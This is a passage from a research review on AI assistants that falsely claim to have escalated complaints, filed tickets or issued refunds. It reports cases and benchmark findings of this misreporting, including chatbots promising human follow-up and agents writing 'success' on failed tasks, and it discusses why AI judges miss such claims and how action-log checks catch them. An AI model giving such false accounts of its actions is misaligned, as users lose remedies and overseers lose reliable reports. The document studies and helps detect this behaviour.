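Hsu and colleagues then checked whether they had found a smaller effect because their participants were less interested in Twitter. They analyzed 123 people who browsed their own Twitter feeds, most of them recruited for follow-up experiments that copied more of the original design. Average satisfaction was about the same with the working slider as with no setting, and any increase was probably no more than 0.43 points. People with a slider felt more in control even if they never touched it, as the sovereignty mechanism predicts, but those who never touched it were no more satisfied. When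 they reported feeling in control, they may have meant that they could have changed the feed, while people who used the slider may have meant that they had changed it.

The most interesting explanation for the gap between the two studies is that the original slider wasn't a true placebo. The feed in the 2018 experiment showed only ten posts at a time, so moving even the non-working slider brought up new ones. In the later experiment, people could scroll for more posts instead. If this explanation is right, part of the original one-point effect came from seeing new posts.

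It also suggests asking whether users of any placebo control got something useful from it by accident. An assistant that falsely claims to have reported a fault may also suggest a workaround that solves the problem. The user could leave satisfied because of the workaround, and a survey after the chat would make the false claim look more satisfying than it was.

### An AI that was not there

A slider misleads people mainly by its appearance. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022) examines what happens when people are simply told that software is helping them, which is closer to what a chatbot does.

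In the first experiment, participants unscrambled 20 words. The researchers told one group that the difficulty would adapt to their mistakes, a second that an AI would adapt it by reading their heart rate and facial expressions through a webcam, and a third that it would not adapt. But everyone received the same 20 words in random order. The analysis covered 255 people.

Those who believed that the puzzles adapted to their mistakes expected to do better than the group without help, and rated their performance higher afterwards. The more elaborate webcam story had no clear effect on either rating. In a second experiment, 100 people each tried the puzzles with and without the supposed webcam AI, and this time the story raised their ratings of their own performance. Neither experiment found a significant difference in the number of errors.

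People also reported seeing help that didn't exist. On a seven-point scale of how well the puzzles had adapted, the group without help gave an average rating of 3.54, the webcam group 4.00 and the group who thought their mistakes affected the puzzles 4.30. That last group could have checked the claim by making a few deliberate mistakes and watching for easier words. People can evidently keep believing a false statement even when they could test it, probably because most have no reason to.

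But ratings fell after participants tried the puzzles. On average, they rated how well they would do compared with the other groups at 4.12 out of 7 beforehand and 2.93 afterwards. The drop was about the same with or without the imaginary help, so the participants who were told the story still gave higher ratings after 15 minutes of puzzles.

Kloft and colleagues (2023) conclude that expectations strongly affect how people assess an AI system, whether or not it functions. Participants in a study of new software may therefore praise an assistant for help it never gave. The same effect could distort a company's customer surveys.

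### Being heard when it changes nothing

People who complain to a support assistant often want someone to know what happened, as well as a fix. Fairness researchers call the chance to express a view "voice", and some research suggests that voice has value even when it can't affect the result.

Lind, Kanfer and Earley tested this in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990). An experimenter set students a goal for a task. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter set the goal, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Those who spoke before the decision thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still thought it fairer than those who never spoke did. Feeling in control explained only part of the benefit, which suggests that people also value the respect implied by being asked.

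This is probably the best experimental support for the idea that an acknowledgement can comfort someone without changing anything. But the students who spoke late had a real listener and could tell from the order of events that the goal already existed, so the benefit did not depend on a false promise. If the benefit carries over to chatbots at all, an assistant might provide some of it by responding carefully to what the user wrote, without claiming that anyone else would read it.

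Voice can also reduce satisfaction. In experiments on unfair pay in the late 1970s, Folger and colleagues found that under some conditions people who had been able to object were more dissatisfied than people who had not, which they called the frustration effect. Having a say can raise hopes of a better result and may make an unchanged one harder to accept, particularly if other people agree that it is unfair.

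*When Employees Stop Talking and Start Fighting* (De Vries, Jehn and Terwel, 2012) examines "pseudo voice", in which managers invite opinions they don't intend to consider. Employees who thought their managers did this tended to speak up less, and their teams had more conflict. The study was a survey, so unhappy teams may also have been quicker to suspect their managers. It is still relevant to users who discover a false acknowledgement, because it measured the belief that an invitation to speak was never sincere.

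Vaccaro (2020), in *Configuration and control in social media systems*, found that letting users appeal moderation decisions did not make the system seem fairer, more trustworthy or more accountable, although users had asked for human review of automated decisions. If real appeals don't reliably improve people's opinion of a platform, it is doubtful that fake ones would.

### From a slider to a promise

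Based on this research, a chatbot's false acknowledgement will probably make some users feel better at first, because they expect a result and believe what they have read. The size of the effect is hard to predict, because support chats differ from these experiments in some ways that would strengthen it and others that would weaken it.

A false acknowledgement could initially raise satisfaction more than a slider that does nothing. Most participants in the feed experiments ignored the setting, and they had no problem to solve, whereas a user who asks for a human wants something particular done about a problem. Without the false acknowledgement, that user would also get a refusal, which is worse than not having a slider. Facebook's assistant, for example, would have had to tell Fisk Bennett that it could not help him get paid.

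But a user who is told that a supervisor will call also expects something specific. A shuffled feed nearly always contains a few popular posts, so a person who believes in the slider can find evidence that it worked. If the supervisor never calls, the user has no comparable evidence. Doubao reportedly promised a refund, and it is even easier to tell whether a refund has arrived.

The expectations mechanism would then work against the company. Kosch and colleagues describe an experiment by Michalco and others in which players read good or bad ratings of a game before trying it. Good ratings made people like the game more if it lived up to them, but judge it especially harshly if it didn't. Likewise, a user told by the assistant to expect a call within one business day might end up angrier than one who learned immediately that no call was coming.

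Whether this happens depends on how often users find out. As a rough calculation, suppose a false acknowledgement raises satisfaction by *g* points compared with an honest refusal, and discovering the truth later lowers it by *l* points. If a share *p* of users discover the truth, the average effect is

g − p × l

Suppose a false confirmation raises every user's satisfaction by one point, and finding out that it was false lowers it by three. Users are then less satisfied overall once more than a third of them find out. That might take a long time if the assistant falsely says "I've noted your preference" about font size, but it would not take long if the assistant falsely promised a payment.

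A survey at the end of the chat measures *g* but not *l*, because users haven't had time to discover that the assistant's claim was false. The feed experiments had a similar limit, since they measured satisfaction after a minute with a slider that responded immediately. Hsu and colleagues say that researchers still need to study settings whose effects are delayed or never visible, such as one that is supposed to delete personal data. An assistant's statement that "I've passed this on" is much more like those settings than like the slider.

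To test this directly, researchers could recruit people with a real but minor problem and randomly assign them to an assistant that escalates it, one that says it can't and gives them a form, or one that falsely says it has. They would ask about satisfaction right after the chat and again a week later, then tell the third group the truth and ask once more. They would also record who used the form or contacted support another way, since a user can be satisfied with the chat and still lose the chance to get the problem fixed.

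## What harm does it do, and can it be benign?

A false acknowledgement mostly does harm by stopping people from doing something else that might have worked, such as filling in a form, writing to a bank or calling a friend. It can be harmless if the user had no other option and did not rely on it. But it rarely meets the conditions that make other well-meant deceptions acceptable, because it usually hides something the user needs to know and the assistant could have replied honestly. Whether it counts as deceptive design depends mainly on whether the definition requires that the designer knew about it.

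### Who bears the harm

Suppose a customer has 30 days to dispute a charge and mentions it to the company's assistant on day 20. If the assistant says it can't help, the customer still has ten days to write to the right address. If it says "I've opened a dispute for you", the customer will probably wait, and may not become suspicious until day 35. The false acknowledgement would then be the reason the customer missed the deadline, even though the wrong charge was somebody else's mistake.

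Waiting is more dangerous in an emergency. Someone who believes a human is about to take over the chat, as ChatGPT told Zane Shamblin, has a reason to wait instead of calling a crisis line.

A false acknowledgement can also lead people to reveal more. *Deceived by Design* (2018), a report on privacy settings by the Norwegian Consumer Council (Forbrukerrådet), cites research in which people who felt more in control took more risks with sensitive information. If that holds for chatbots, a user who believes "I've deleted that from your records" may then share things they would otherwise keep private.

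How much a user loses depends on what they would have done if they had been told the truth. Someone who dislikes the colour of a button but would never have filled in a form about it loses almost nothing.

Falsely telling one user that a fault was reported can still harm other users, who keep running into the unreported fault. They never saw the false statement, so being more skeptical of chatbots wouldn't protect them.

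The company loses information about its own product. According to the Prindle Institute (2016), an ethics centre, dummy thermostats reportedly cut service calls by more than 75%. If so, the engineers also lost most of the calls from which they could have learned which rooms were too hot. A company with a chatbot can recover some of this information by searching stored conversations for complaints, but it has less reason to search if it believes the assistant is already passing them on.

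False acknowledgements also make true ones less credible. In the earlier invented example, the two companies' assistants gave a total of 109 confirmations, 98 of them true. A customer who can't tell the assistants apart should therefore expect a confirmation to be true only about 90% of the time, even from the company with the working tool. Some of that company's customers will also phone to check, and it will have to pay for those calls.

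### How many reports get lost?

The numbers in this example are invented. An app sometimes deletes people's notes, and 1,000 users notice. Of these, 200 tell the app's assistant, and 16 of the other 800 find the report form by themselves.

If the assistant says "I can't report this, but here is the form", 30% of the 200 fill it in. If it falsely says "I've reported it", only 5% do, because the rest think the report has already been made. For comparison, the last column shows an assistant with a reporting tool that works 98% of the time.

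| | "I can't report this, but here is the form" | "I've reported it" (false) | "I've reported it" (working tool) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who tell the assistant | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Reports they send through the form | 60 | 10 | 0 |
| Reports the assistant sends | 0 | 0 | 196 |
| Reports from users who find the form themselves | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Total reports | 76 | 26 | 212 |

Suppose the company investigates a fault after 50 reports. With the honest assistant, it receives them once about 660 users have noticed the fault. With the false acknowledgement, it takes about 1,920 users, so nearly 1,300 more people have trouble with their notes before anyone investigates. With the working tool, it takes only about 240.

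The number of lost reports is

n × (a − b)

where *n* is the number of people who tell the assistant, *a* is the share who use the form after an honest answer, and *b* is the share who use it anyway after a false one. Here that is 200 × (0.30 − 0.05), or 50 reports.

No published study seems to have measured *a* or *b* for a support assistant. If hardly anyone fills in forms, *a* is small and the company loses few reports because of the false acknowledgement. Being honest about the missing tool would then help the company little, and connecting a tool would help it far more.

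### Why users seldom find out

A study of programming chats suggests that users learn that an assistant has overstated its abilities mainly when they can see it fail.

O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, examined conversations from 2023 and 2024 with a chatbot that had no tools and couldn't open web pages, run code, make images or remember earlier sessions. They used language models to search 11,429 conversations involving Python programming for requests that assumed an ability the chatbot lacked. They checked the candidates by hand and confirmed that 450 conversations contained at least one such request.

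The most common assumption, in 221 conversations, was that the chatbot could read a web page or other online source. In another 62, the user wanted something other than text, usually a picture. The chatbot explicitly said it couldn't do something in 62.9% of the conversations about non-text output, but in only 25.3% of those about online sources.

O'Brien and colleagues then checked whether people repeated the same kind of request, using internet addresses as a rough way to identify them. Nobody in the picture group repeated it in a second conversation. In the web group 18% did, and they accounted for nearly half of the group's conversations.

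This makes sense if users correct their beliefs when they see a failure. They can easily see that a picture is missing, but a summary of a page the chatbot never opened looks like any other summary. However, the people who didn't get a picture may have stopped using the chatbot, which would remove them from the data. The refusal rates aren't quite comparable either, because the researchers left out people who seemed content to receive code for drawing a picture.

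A false acknowledgement is usually closer to the web summary, because the user can't tell a ticket that doesn't exist from one waiting in a queue. One person in the study asked for a reminder to call someone in two days. The chatbot said it had set one for 2pm, but it couldn't set reminders. The user could discover this only by remembering the call unaided and noticing that no reminder had come.

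In five other conversations, users tried to reset the chat, usually by typing "clear". This had no effect, but the chatbot never told them the command did not exist, and it answered one user with "Understood!" The users carried on, and the transcripts don't show whether they thought the chatbot had forgotten what came before.

People who notice a problem may blame the wrong thing. When one user's program crashed because the chatbot had made up some column names in a dataset, the chatbot told the user to check the dataset. Similarly, a customer who never hears back about a complaint may think the support staff ignored it, when they never received it.

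The wording of a false acknowledgement gives users little reason to be suspicious. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, showed 34 people aged 18 to 29 pairs of chatbot replies, one manipulative and one neutral. They readily noticed when a chatbot posed as an authority or pried into private matters, but often missed or excused flattery and politeness. "I've passed this on to the team" is ordinary customer-service language, so people would probably miss it too, though the study did not test it.

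### The case for benevolent deception

In *Benevolent Deception in Human Computer Interaction*, Adar, Tan and Teevan (2013) challenged the assumption that good design is always honest. They defined benevolent deception as deception "aimed at benefitting the user as well as the developer", and argued that designers already use it but rarely discuss it.

Pacific Standard's *How Should We Program Computers to Deceive?* recounts an example from the telephone networks of the 1960s. When the switching equipment made a mistake, engineers let the call go through to the wrong number instead of playing an error message. Most callers assumed that they had misdialled, hung up and tried again, which was the right thing to do even though they were wrong about the cause.

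Another example is a robot that helps patients recover the use of an arm. Adar described it in Vice's *If My Smartphone Was Really That Smart It Would Lie To Me*. A patient who managed ten degrees of movement yesterday reaches ten again today, but the robot reports nine. Knowing that ten is possible, the patient pushes harder and gets to eleven.

A "save" button in a program that already saves every keystroke is closer to a false acknowledgement. The button does nothing, but it correctly reassures people who don't know about the automatic saving that their work is safe.

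These benign deceptions either encourage people to do something useful or hide a detail they don't need. A false acknowledgement usually encourages people to do nothing and hides the fact that would have prompted them to act. A chatbot that said "I've saved that" in a program with automatic saving would be much easier to defend.

The definition also refers to a deception's aim. If a false acknowledgement is a by-product of training, it may have no aim. It could still be harmless, but a company couldn't defend it as a considered attempt to help the user.

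### What the debate about placebos adds

Doctors have argued for much longer about whether they may deceive patients for their own good. Hsu and colleagues, who ran the slider experiment described earlier, summarize the debate. Critics say that secretly giving a patient a sham treatment is dishonest, takes a decision away from the patient and could make people trust doctors less. The American Medical Association's guidelines prohibit placebo treatment without the patient's informed consent.

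But many patients seem willing to accept some deception. In a 2013 survey, 76% of participants thought a placebo treatment was acceptable if the doctor was certain it would help, while about 21% thought placebos were never acceptable.

A false acknowledgement is seldom benign. A placebo can ease pain because what a patient expects affects what the patient feels. Falsely telling a customer that a support ticket was filed may similarly make them less anxious, but it can't restore lost notes or refund a charge, and it makes the problem less likely to get attention.

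Asking for consent in advance doesn't work well either. Adar discussed a map app that tells habitually late people to leave earlier than necessary. He thought this was more acceptable if users had chosen it than if the company had decided what kind of people they should be. Users who had chosen it would know the departure time was false but could play along, as people do with a clock they have set ten minutes fast. Customers who had agreed to hear some false confirmations couldn't do this, because they would have to check every confirmation that mattered.

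Open-label placebos are a better model. Doctors tell patients that the treatment is a placebo, and it can still work. An assistant could likewise say that it can't send a complaint to anyone, but offer to help the user write down what happened. The user might still get some of the comfort of being heard while knowing that no one has received the complaint.

### Would a false acknowledgement pass?

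To judge a case, it helps to ask whether the user would approve if they knew the truth, whether anyone loses something, and whether an honest reply could have served the same purpose.

Falsely telling users that their case was escalated usually isn't benign. Users who ask whether a human will really see their case, as Daniel Fisk Bennett did, clearly want to know. They lose time, and the company doesn't receive their report. The assistant could instead be honest that it can't escalate the case and explain who can.

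A false claim to have saved a minor preference is harder to condemn. Suppose an assistant says "I've noted that you like short answers" and keeps its answers short for the rest of the chat, but saves nothing. The user may never come back, and if they do, they can repeat the preference in a few seconds. Plenty of people wouldn't mind. But the assistant could have said "I'll keep it short in this chat", which is true and just as pleasant to read, so the false claim has very little benefit.

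Hsu and colleagues describe a case where honesty might do harm. A person with an eating disorder keeps searching for dieting videos and presses a button to see more like them, and the platform quietly ignores the request. The argument is that the person would endorse this for the sake of their health. An assistant might similarly claim to have saved a dangerously low calorie target when it had not. There is a serious argument for this lie, because an open refusal could drive the user to a less careful app.

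But the user may discover the lie the next day by asking about the target and finding that it is gone. The lie also requires the company to decide in secret which of a person's wishes to ignore, and it would be convenient for the company to do the same with requests that merely cost it money.

### Calming someone in distress

The best candidate for a benign false acknowledgement is one that keeps a distressed person safe. Pacific Standard describes a precedent, a fake bus stop outside a home for older people in Düsseldorf. It has a bench and an official-looking sign, but no bus ever stops there. Residents with dementia who wander off to find their way home sit down to wait for the bus. After a while, someone gently invites them back inside.

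The fake bus stop is hard to object to. A resident with dementia may not be able to use the truth to stay safe, and may otherwise get lost in the city. The stop also depends on staff actually coming out.

An assistant might falsely tell a suicidal person that a trained human will join the chat in ten minutes. If the person waits and the crisis eases, the lie may have saved a life. Someone who thinks lying is always wrong would still reject it, but many people would find that position hard to accept.

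However, for this argument to hold, the false promise would have to help more often than an honest reply from the same assistant. The assistant could keep talking, say that it can't bring anyone into the chat, and urge the person to call a crisis line or someone nearby. The false promise makes that call seem less necessary, and if nobody has joined after ten minutes, the person may feel abandoned while still in danger. No experiment has compared the two replies, and it would be very hard to justify one that made the false promise to people in real danger.

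The Düsseldorf staff can see who is sitting on the bench and how they are reacting, while an assistant has only the text of the chat and can't send anyone to the user. If a company could arrange for a human to join the chat within ten minutes, the assistant could truthfully promise that and wouldn't need to lie.

### Is it deceptive design?

The designer Harry Brignull coined the term "dark pattern" in 2010 for tricks in websites and apps that make people do things they didn't mean to do. His website now calls these "deceptive design". *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) similarly defines dark patterns as design practices that manipulate people's behaviour against their intentions, often for profit. A false acknowledgement fits both definitions fairly well, since a user who meant to report a fault leaves it unreported.

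The "illusion of control" described by the Norwegian Consumer Council (Forbrukerrådet) is an even closer match. The council argued that controls should do what users expect, and that giving people only an illusion of control can be a dark pattern. One of its examples was a Facebook setting headed "You control whether we use data from partners to show you ads". The setting limited some advertising but gave users no choice about what data Facebook collected from those partners.

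The council also tested Google's promise that users could "easily delete specific items or entire topics". The first two testers followed 30 to 40 links without finding the option to delete their whole location history. When they found it through a web search, the only confirmation was a pop-up message. A chatbot user who reads "I've deleted that" similarly has only the company's own software to rely on. The Facebook setting and the Google option did do something, whereas a chatbot that falsely acknowledges a request may have done nothing.

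The main dispute is whether a dark pattern has to be intentional. Shi and colleagues quote an influential definition by Luguri and Strahilevitz, under which designers of dark patterns "knowingly confuse users", prevent them from expressing their preferences or manipulate them into certain actions. By that definition, a model's sentence isn't a dark pattern if nobody at the company knew the model would write it.

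Shi and colleagues propose a broader definition for language models, which covers manipulative or deceptive strategies "whether intentional or emergent". They argue that outsiders often can't tell whether a company designed a behaviour or it emerged from training, so researchers should look at whether it predictably moves users away from their own interests. A false acknowledgement meets that standard when it predictably stops people from seeking a remedy.

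A good argument for keeping intent in the definition of a dark pattern is that, without it, the term would also cover a broken web form that displays "Thank you for your report" and would no longer distinguish manipulation from a bug. But accidental deception leaves the person who filled in the form just as badly off as deliberate deception would.

Knowledge is probably a better dividing line than original purpose. New York didn't install its crossing buttons to mislead anyone, but it left them in place knowing that most did nothing. A company is in a similar position once it learns from complaints or its own tests that its assistant invents escalations. If it could fix the problem and chooses not to, it is fair to say that it misleads users "knowingly", even if no employee wrote the false sentence.

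### Do the benchmarks cover it?

DarkBench, the best-known test of dark patterns in language models, does not have a category for false acknowledgements. It uses 660 prompts to look for six patterns:

- favouring the developer's own brand
- building a false friendship to keep the user
- sycophancy
- pretending to be a person
- producing harmful material
- changing the meaning of a text when asked to summarize or reword it

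A promise to phone the user tomorrow might count as pretending to be a person, but "I've filed a ticket" wouldn't obviously fit any of the categories of dark patterns that Kran and colleagues use. They derived these categories mainly from the incentives of companies that sell chatbot subscriptions, and they don't claim to cover everything. They tested the models without tools, so there were no tool calls to compare with a model's claims. The 14 models showed dark patterns in 48% of conversations on average, but this figure can't be used to estimate how often assistants make false acknowledgements.

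None of the 11 kinds of dark pattern in Shi and colleagues' study covers these false claims either, although the researchers refined their list using 482 reported incidents. The closest is "opaque reasoning processes", which includes confident answers based on invented facts or misleading justifications.

The instructions for a more recent detector, in *AI Watchdog* (2026), define harmful generation to include "stating false information as fact". Taken literally, this would cover false acknowledgements. But a detector with access only to the conversation can't determine whether "I've filed a ticket" is false.

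The closest match is *ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft project for auditing AI systems. It tested three models for "conversational misrepresentation", which includes claims about a system's state that go beyond the available evidence. A false claim to have filed a ticket would qualify, intentional or not. The researchers ran 120 simulated conversations with each model and had other models judge the transcripts.

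The results depended heavily on which model judged the conversations. GPT-5.5 rated 64% of Claude Opus 4.7's conversations free of deception, while Grok 4.3 rated 99% of the same conversations free of it. These rates cover many kinds of deception, and the researchers do not report a separate rate for false acknowledgements.

Such an audit could also miss some of these false claims because of how it applies its criteria. In ASSERT, the judge sets a criterion aside if the conversation gave the model no opportunity to meet or break it. Fogliato and colleagues give the example of "false claims about tool execution", which doesn't apply if the system never called a tool. If an assistant says "I've filed a ticket" without calling a tool, the judge would therefore set that criterion aside and have to catch the claim under a different one.

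## How can a false acknowledgement be detected?

A company can detect most false acknowledgements by comparing the assistant's claims with the action log, then looking for the ticket or note in the system that should hold it. Detectors that read only the conversation are less reliable, because a true confirmation and a false one can use the same words. Asking the assistant whether it did something is a poor test. People outside the company can't see the log, but they can submit test reports and check through another channel whether they arrived.

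### Checking a claim against the log

The basic procedure has four steps:

1. List each claim of action in the reply separately.
2. Name the tool call that would make each claim true.
3. Search the action log for that call. It must come from this conversation, concern this user's request, precede the claim and have a successful result.
4. Look in the destination system for the ticket, note or refund.

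Suppose a customer tells a shop's AI assistant that the shop charged them twice and sends receipts in the wrong language. The assistant replies: "Sorry about that! I've opened a ticket with our billing team, switched your receipts to English and requested a refund for the second charge. Someone will email you by Friday." The table applies the procedure to this reply.

| Claim | Call that would make it true | Action log | Destination system | Verdict |
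|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened a ticket with billing | `create_ticket` | Call made, result "OK" | No ticket in the billing queue | False, because the tool lost the ticket |
| Switched receipts to English | `save_preference` | Call made, result "OK" | Account set to English | True |
| Requested a refund | `request_refund` | No call | No refund request | False |
| Someone will email by Friday | No single call | Nothing to find | No ticket that would prompt an email | Unsupported; check again after Friday |

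A check of the log alone would have passed the first claim. *Autonomous Research Agents*, a 2026 survey of AI systems that do scientific work, warns that an agent's account of its work can still sound confident and show no sign of a problem after such a failure.

If an assistant has no reporting tool, the procedure ends at the second step. The assistant cannot make any call that would alert the developers, so the company can count every claim of "I've alerted the developers" as false without searching the log. ChatGPT's claim to have manually flagged Allan Brooks's conversation can be identified as false at this step.

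*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) tried the first three steps on 5,851 coding sessions from the SWE-chat collection. A language model extracted 20,641 claims from the agents' final messages. If a claim named a file or command, a simple rule searched the log for that name. Rules settled 45% of the claims, and a language model judged nearly all the others.

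One agent said it had created pull request 117, a proposed code change. Its log contained eleven commands for inspecting an automated test run and then some file reads, but no command to create a pull request. The number made the claim look specific, like the case number that Facebook's assistant gave Daniel Fisk Bennett.

The model that judged the remaining claims accepted too many as supported. In a sample of 99, it judged that the log supported 67%, while a person reading the same logs found support for only 36%. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore draw no conclusion from their overall rate of unsupported claims. Extraction can also introduce errors. When they checked the similar step of extracting agents' plans, 33 of 171 extracted items were not in the text.

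A support assistant should be easier to check than a coding agent, because it has fewer tools and most of its claims are about a short list of actions. A company could write rules to check nearly all of these claims and have a person check the rest.

The rules must also find the right call, because a search for any successful `create_ticket` call might accept a ticket the customer opened last week about something else. In *Actions with Receipts*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar problem by attaching genuine claims to genuine records that they did not come from. A system that stored the evidence and the log separately caught 18% of these swapped claims, and giving both the same run number raised this only to 23%. Tying each claim to the exact place in the run where the agent had made it raised the rate to 99%. The claims were answers that cited documents, but a support log can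 contain the same kind of mismatch.

The log also has to come from the software that runs the tools, because a model can write text that looks like a tool call but isn't one. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) gives evaluators a checklist that includes distinguishing code that calls a tool from code that only prints what the tool should do. *LEDGER* (2026), a system for auditing agents, keeps the raw record of each session separate from any later interpretation, so a reviewer who doubts a verdict can check what the software recorded.

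### Advani's study of false success

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) used existing records from two benchmarks to compare agents' claims with the state of the destination system, a check similar to the fourth step. The paper calls it "false success" when an agent claims to have completed a task it failed.

In tau2-bench, simulated customers ask an agent for help with flights, shopping or telephone service, and a program compares the final state of the database with what the task required. Advani collected 9,876 conversations with models from eight families, of which 1,730 ended in failure. Advani searched the closing messages of these failures for claims of success such as "has been processed" and admissions of failure such as "I'm unable to". This method classed 616 failures (36%) as false claims of success, 753 as honest and 361 as unclear. A human reader agreed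 with 91.5% of the labels in a sample of 200 that excluded unclear cases.

AppWorld gives agents tasks in simulated email, payment, music and shopping apps. At the end, the agent can write "success" or "fail" in a database field, so nobody has to interpret its wording. The agent made one of these entries in 1,879 failed attempts, and in 1,425 of them (75.8%) it wrote "success."

That figure covers only two of the four agent designs in the AppWorld data. Advani left out the other two because they never wrote "fail", so their "success" reports were uninformative. The figure also excludes runs in which the agent stopped without writing anything.

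In tau2-bench, the share of failures that were false successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model reasoned at length but tended to argue that the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. In AppWorld, the share ranged from 67% for Llama 3 to 89% for DeepSeekCoder, but all four model families tested there are now old.

These figures are all shares of failures, but a customer who reads "your refund has been processed" wants to know how often such claims are true. We can estimate this from the published counts. In tau2-bench, 8,146 conversations succeeded, so about 7% of the real and false successes combined were false. In AppWorld, about 71% of the 2,014 "success" entries from the two designs were false.

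Advani's label is also broader than false acknowledgement. An agent that refunds the wrong amount and then reports a refund has failed the task, but it did issue a refund. Searching the log would find the refund call, but only checking the amount would reveal the error.

The rate was much lower in the telephone tasks, where false successes made up only 3% of failures. In those tasks, the simulated customer could also act on the system and check the result. Agents may make fewer false claims when someone else can see what happened, but Advani treats this only as a hypothesis because it rests on one setting with only 15 false successes.

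### Why AI judges believe confident endings

A company with millions of chats might ask another language model to read them and pick out the false claims. Advani tested five models as judges on about 300 tau2-bench conversations, asking each whether the agent had completed the task. Advani measured their performance by AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false claim of success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

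The highest score any judge reached with any set of instructions was 0.64, by Claude Sonnet 4.5 when Advani removed the agent's closing message. Giving the judges the full task specification, including the actions the agent should have taken, did not improve on this.

Advani's second comparison, in which the judges rated false successes and honest failures, suggests why. The agents had failed in both groups, so a good judge would have rated the groups about equally, but the judges rated the honest failures as much less complete. They seem to have treated a confident closing sentence as evidence that the work was done, like the rater in the earlier example who preferred "I've escalated this" to an honest refusal.

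Judges also scored badly on AppWorld, where the best result was 0.54, but this is much weaker evidence against them. They had to say whether the agent had completed its task, and the test contained only failed runs. The correct answer was always no, so even a perfect judge would have scored about 0.5.

Other researchers have had more success with AI judges. In *DecepEval*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave a judge the facts of each task and asked it whether the agent had misrepresented them. In one example, a tool reported that a file did not exist, but the agent claimed to have downloaded it. On 100 samples, the judge agreed with the combined verdict of five people 97% of the time. Baek and colleagues also found that a judge with set criteria could generally identify agents that claimed success without making the necessary tool calls.

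The difference probably comes from the question the judge is asked. A judge asked "Did the agent succeed?" must reconstruct what should have happened and notice what is missing, while one asked "The tool reported no such file; does the reply say the file was downloaded?" has to do little more than read. In OverclaimBench, Smyth and colleagues likewise used a judge only for this kind of reading.

### Text classifiers and false alarms

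Advani also trained simple classifiers, which learn how strongly particular words and word pairs are associated with false success. On tau2-bench tasks held out from training, the classifiers reached an AUROC of about 0.83, and a far larger neural network did no better.

The classifiers did worse in a new business, scoring 0.66 to 0.70 on average when trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse. The simplest one recovered to 0.83 after training on 100 extra examples of each kind from the new business. So a company would first need to label some of its own conversations, which would require the log or the database anyway.

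The AppWorld classifier scored 0.95 using only the sequence of actions. However, it separated false successes from honest failures, which the agents' own "success" and "fail" entries already distinguish. A company needs to separate false claims of success from true ones. Neither classifier can be used on the other's data, because one takes conversations as input and the other takes lists of actions.

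Even a good classifier can produce mostly false alarms if most confirmations are true. Suppose an assistant with a working ticket tool gives 10,000 confirmations, of which 100 are false. A text classifier that catches 90% of the false ones and wrongly flags 5% of the true ones would produce 90 correct flags and 495 false alarms. A log check that catches 98% and wrongly flags 0.1%, for instance because a record arrived late, would produce 98 correct flags and about 10 false alarms.

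| | Text classifier | Log check |
|---|---|---|
| False confirmations caught | 90 | 98 |
| True confirmations wrongly flagged | 495 | 10 |
| Total flags | 585 | 108 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 15% | 91% |

In general, the share of flags that are correct is

b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

where *b* is the share of confirmations that are false, *r* is the share of false ones the detector catches, and *f* is the share of true ones it wrongly flags. When *b* is small, *f* matters far more than *r*, because there are so many true confirmations to flag by mistake.

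In Advani's results, the classifier flagged the most suspicious 10% of tau2-bench conversations and caught 72% of the false successes, but half of its flags were wrong. About 7% of the conversations were false successes. If only 1% had been, and the classifier had still caught 72% of them and wrongly flagged the same share of the other conversations, only about 12% of its flags would have been correct.

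Advani reports that the best judge caught only 13% of false successes at the same flag rate, but this comparison is unfair. The published figures imply that nearly half of the judge's test conversations were false successes, so even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of conversations could catch only a little over a fifth of the false successes. The classifier still scores higher on AUROC, which is a fairer comparison.

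A log check avoids most of the false alarms because it looks up whether an event took place instead of inferring it from the assistant's style. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) compared the two approaches. In Basu's system, the software that runs the tools signs a record of each call with a key the model doesn't have, so the model can't forge a record. The test used 1,800 simulated responses, two-thirds of them with planted errors. Comparing claims with the signed records caught 94.2% of invented tool calls, while a classifier that used features of the response caught 65% and a set of text patterns caught 20%.

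Basu planted the invented calls by inserting references to records that did not exist. Real cases may be harder to catch, because an assistant that writes "I've let the team know" gives no record number to look up. The system also wrongly flagged 4% of the error-free responses, which would mean about 400 false alarms in the hypothetical example. A check only for missing tickets should be able to produce far fewer, because the system was checking much more than whether a call took place, including whether the model had presented a guess as a fact.

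To detect false acknowledgements, companies should usually start with direct checks, because searching the log for a ticket number takes little effort. A text classifier is mainly useful where the log is missing or incomplete. This is the reverse of Advani's recommendation to use text classifiers to choose conversations for review and save direct checks for higher stakes.

### What a log check misses

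When an assistant promises to do something later, there is no completed action to look up yet. A company can instead check whether the assistant created something that would carry out the promise, such as a scheduled job or a ticket with a deadline, and later check whether the promise was kept. GPT-4o's promises of the food-kiosk drawing would have failed the first check.

Some claims are about systems that the log doesn't cover. ChatGPT told Brooks that phrases such as "escalate this" automatically triggered a moderation flag. Searching the log for tool calls couldn't test this claim, because OpenAI's monitoring runs separately from the chat model. Someone would have to search the monitoring records. The same problem arises when an assistant hands work to another company's agent and repeats what that agent reports.

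A ticket can also exist without anyone reading it. Checking the claim "A human will review this" requires a different record, such as when an employee first opened the ticket. A company could measure how many of its assistant's tickets a person opens within a week.

Checking that the call succeeded and the ticket exists won't reveal whether the ticket leaves out the complaint. For example, a customer might report a dangerous fault and the assistant might file "user has a question about the product". Basu notes that signed records can miss this kind of misleading paraphrase. Someone has to compare tickets with the conversations, at least for a sample.

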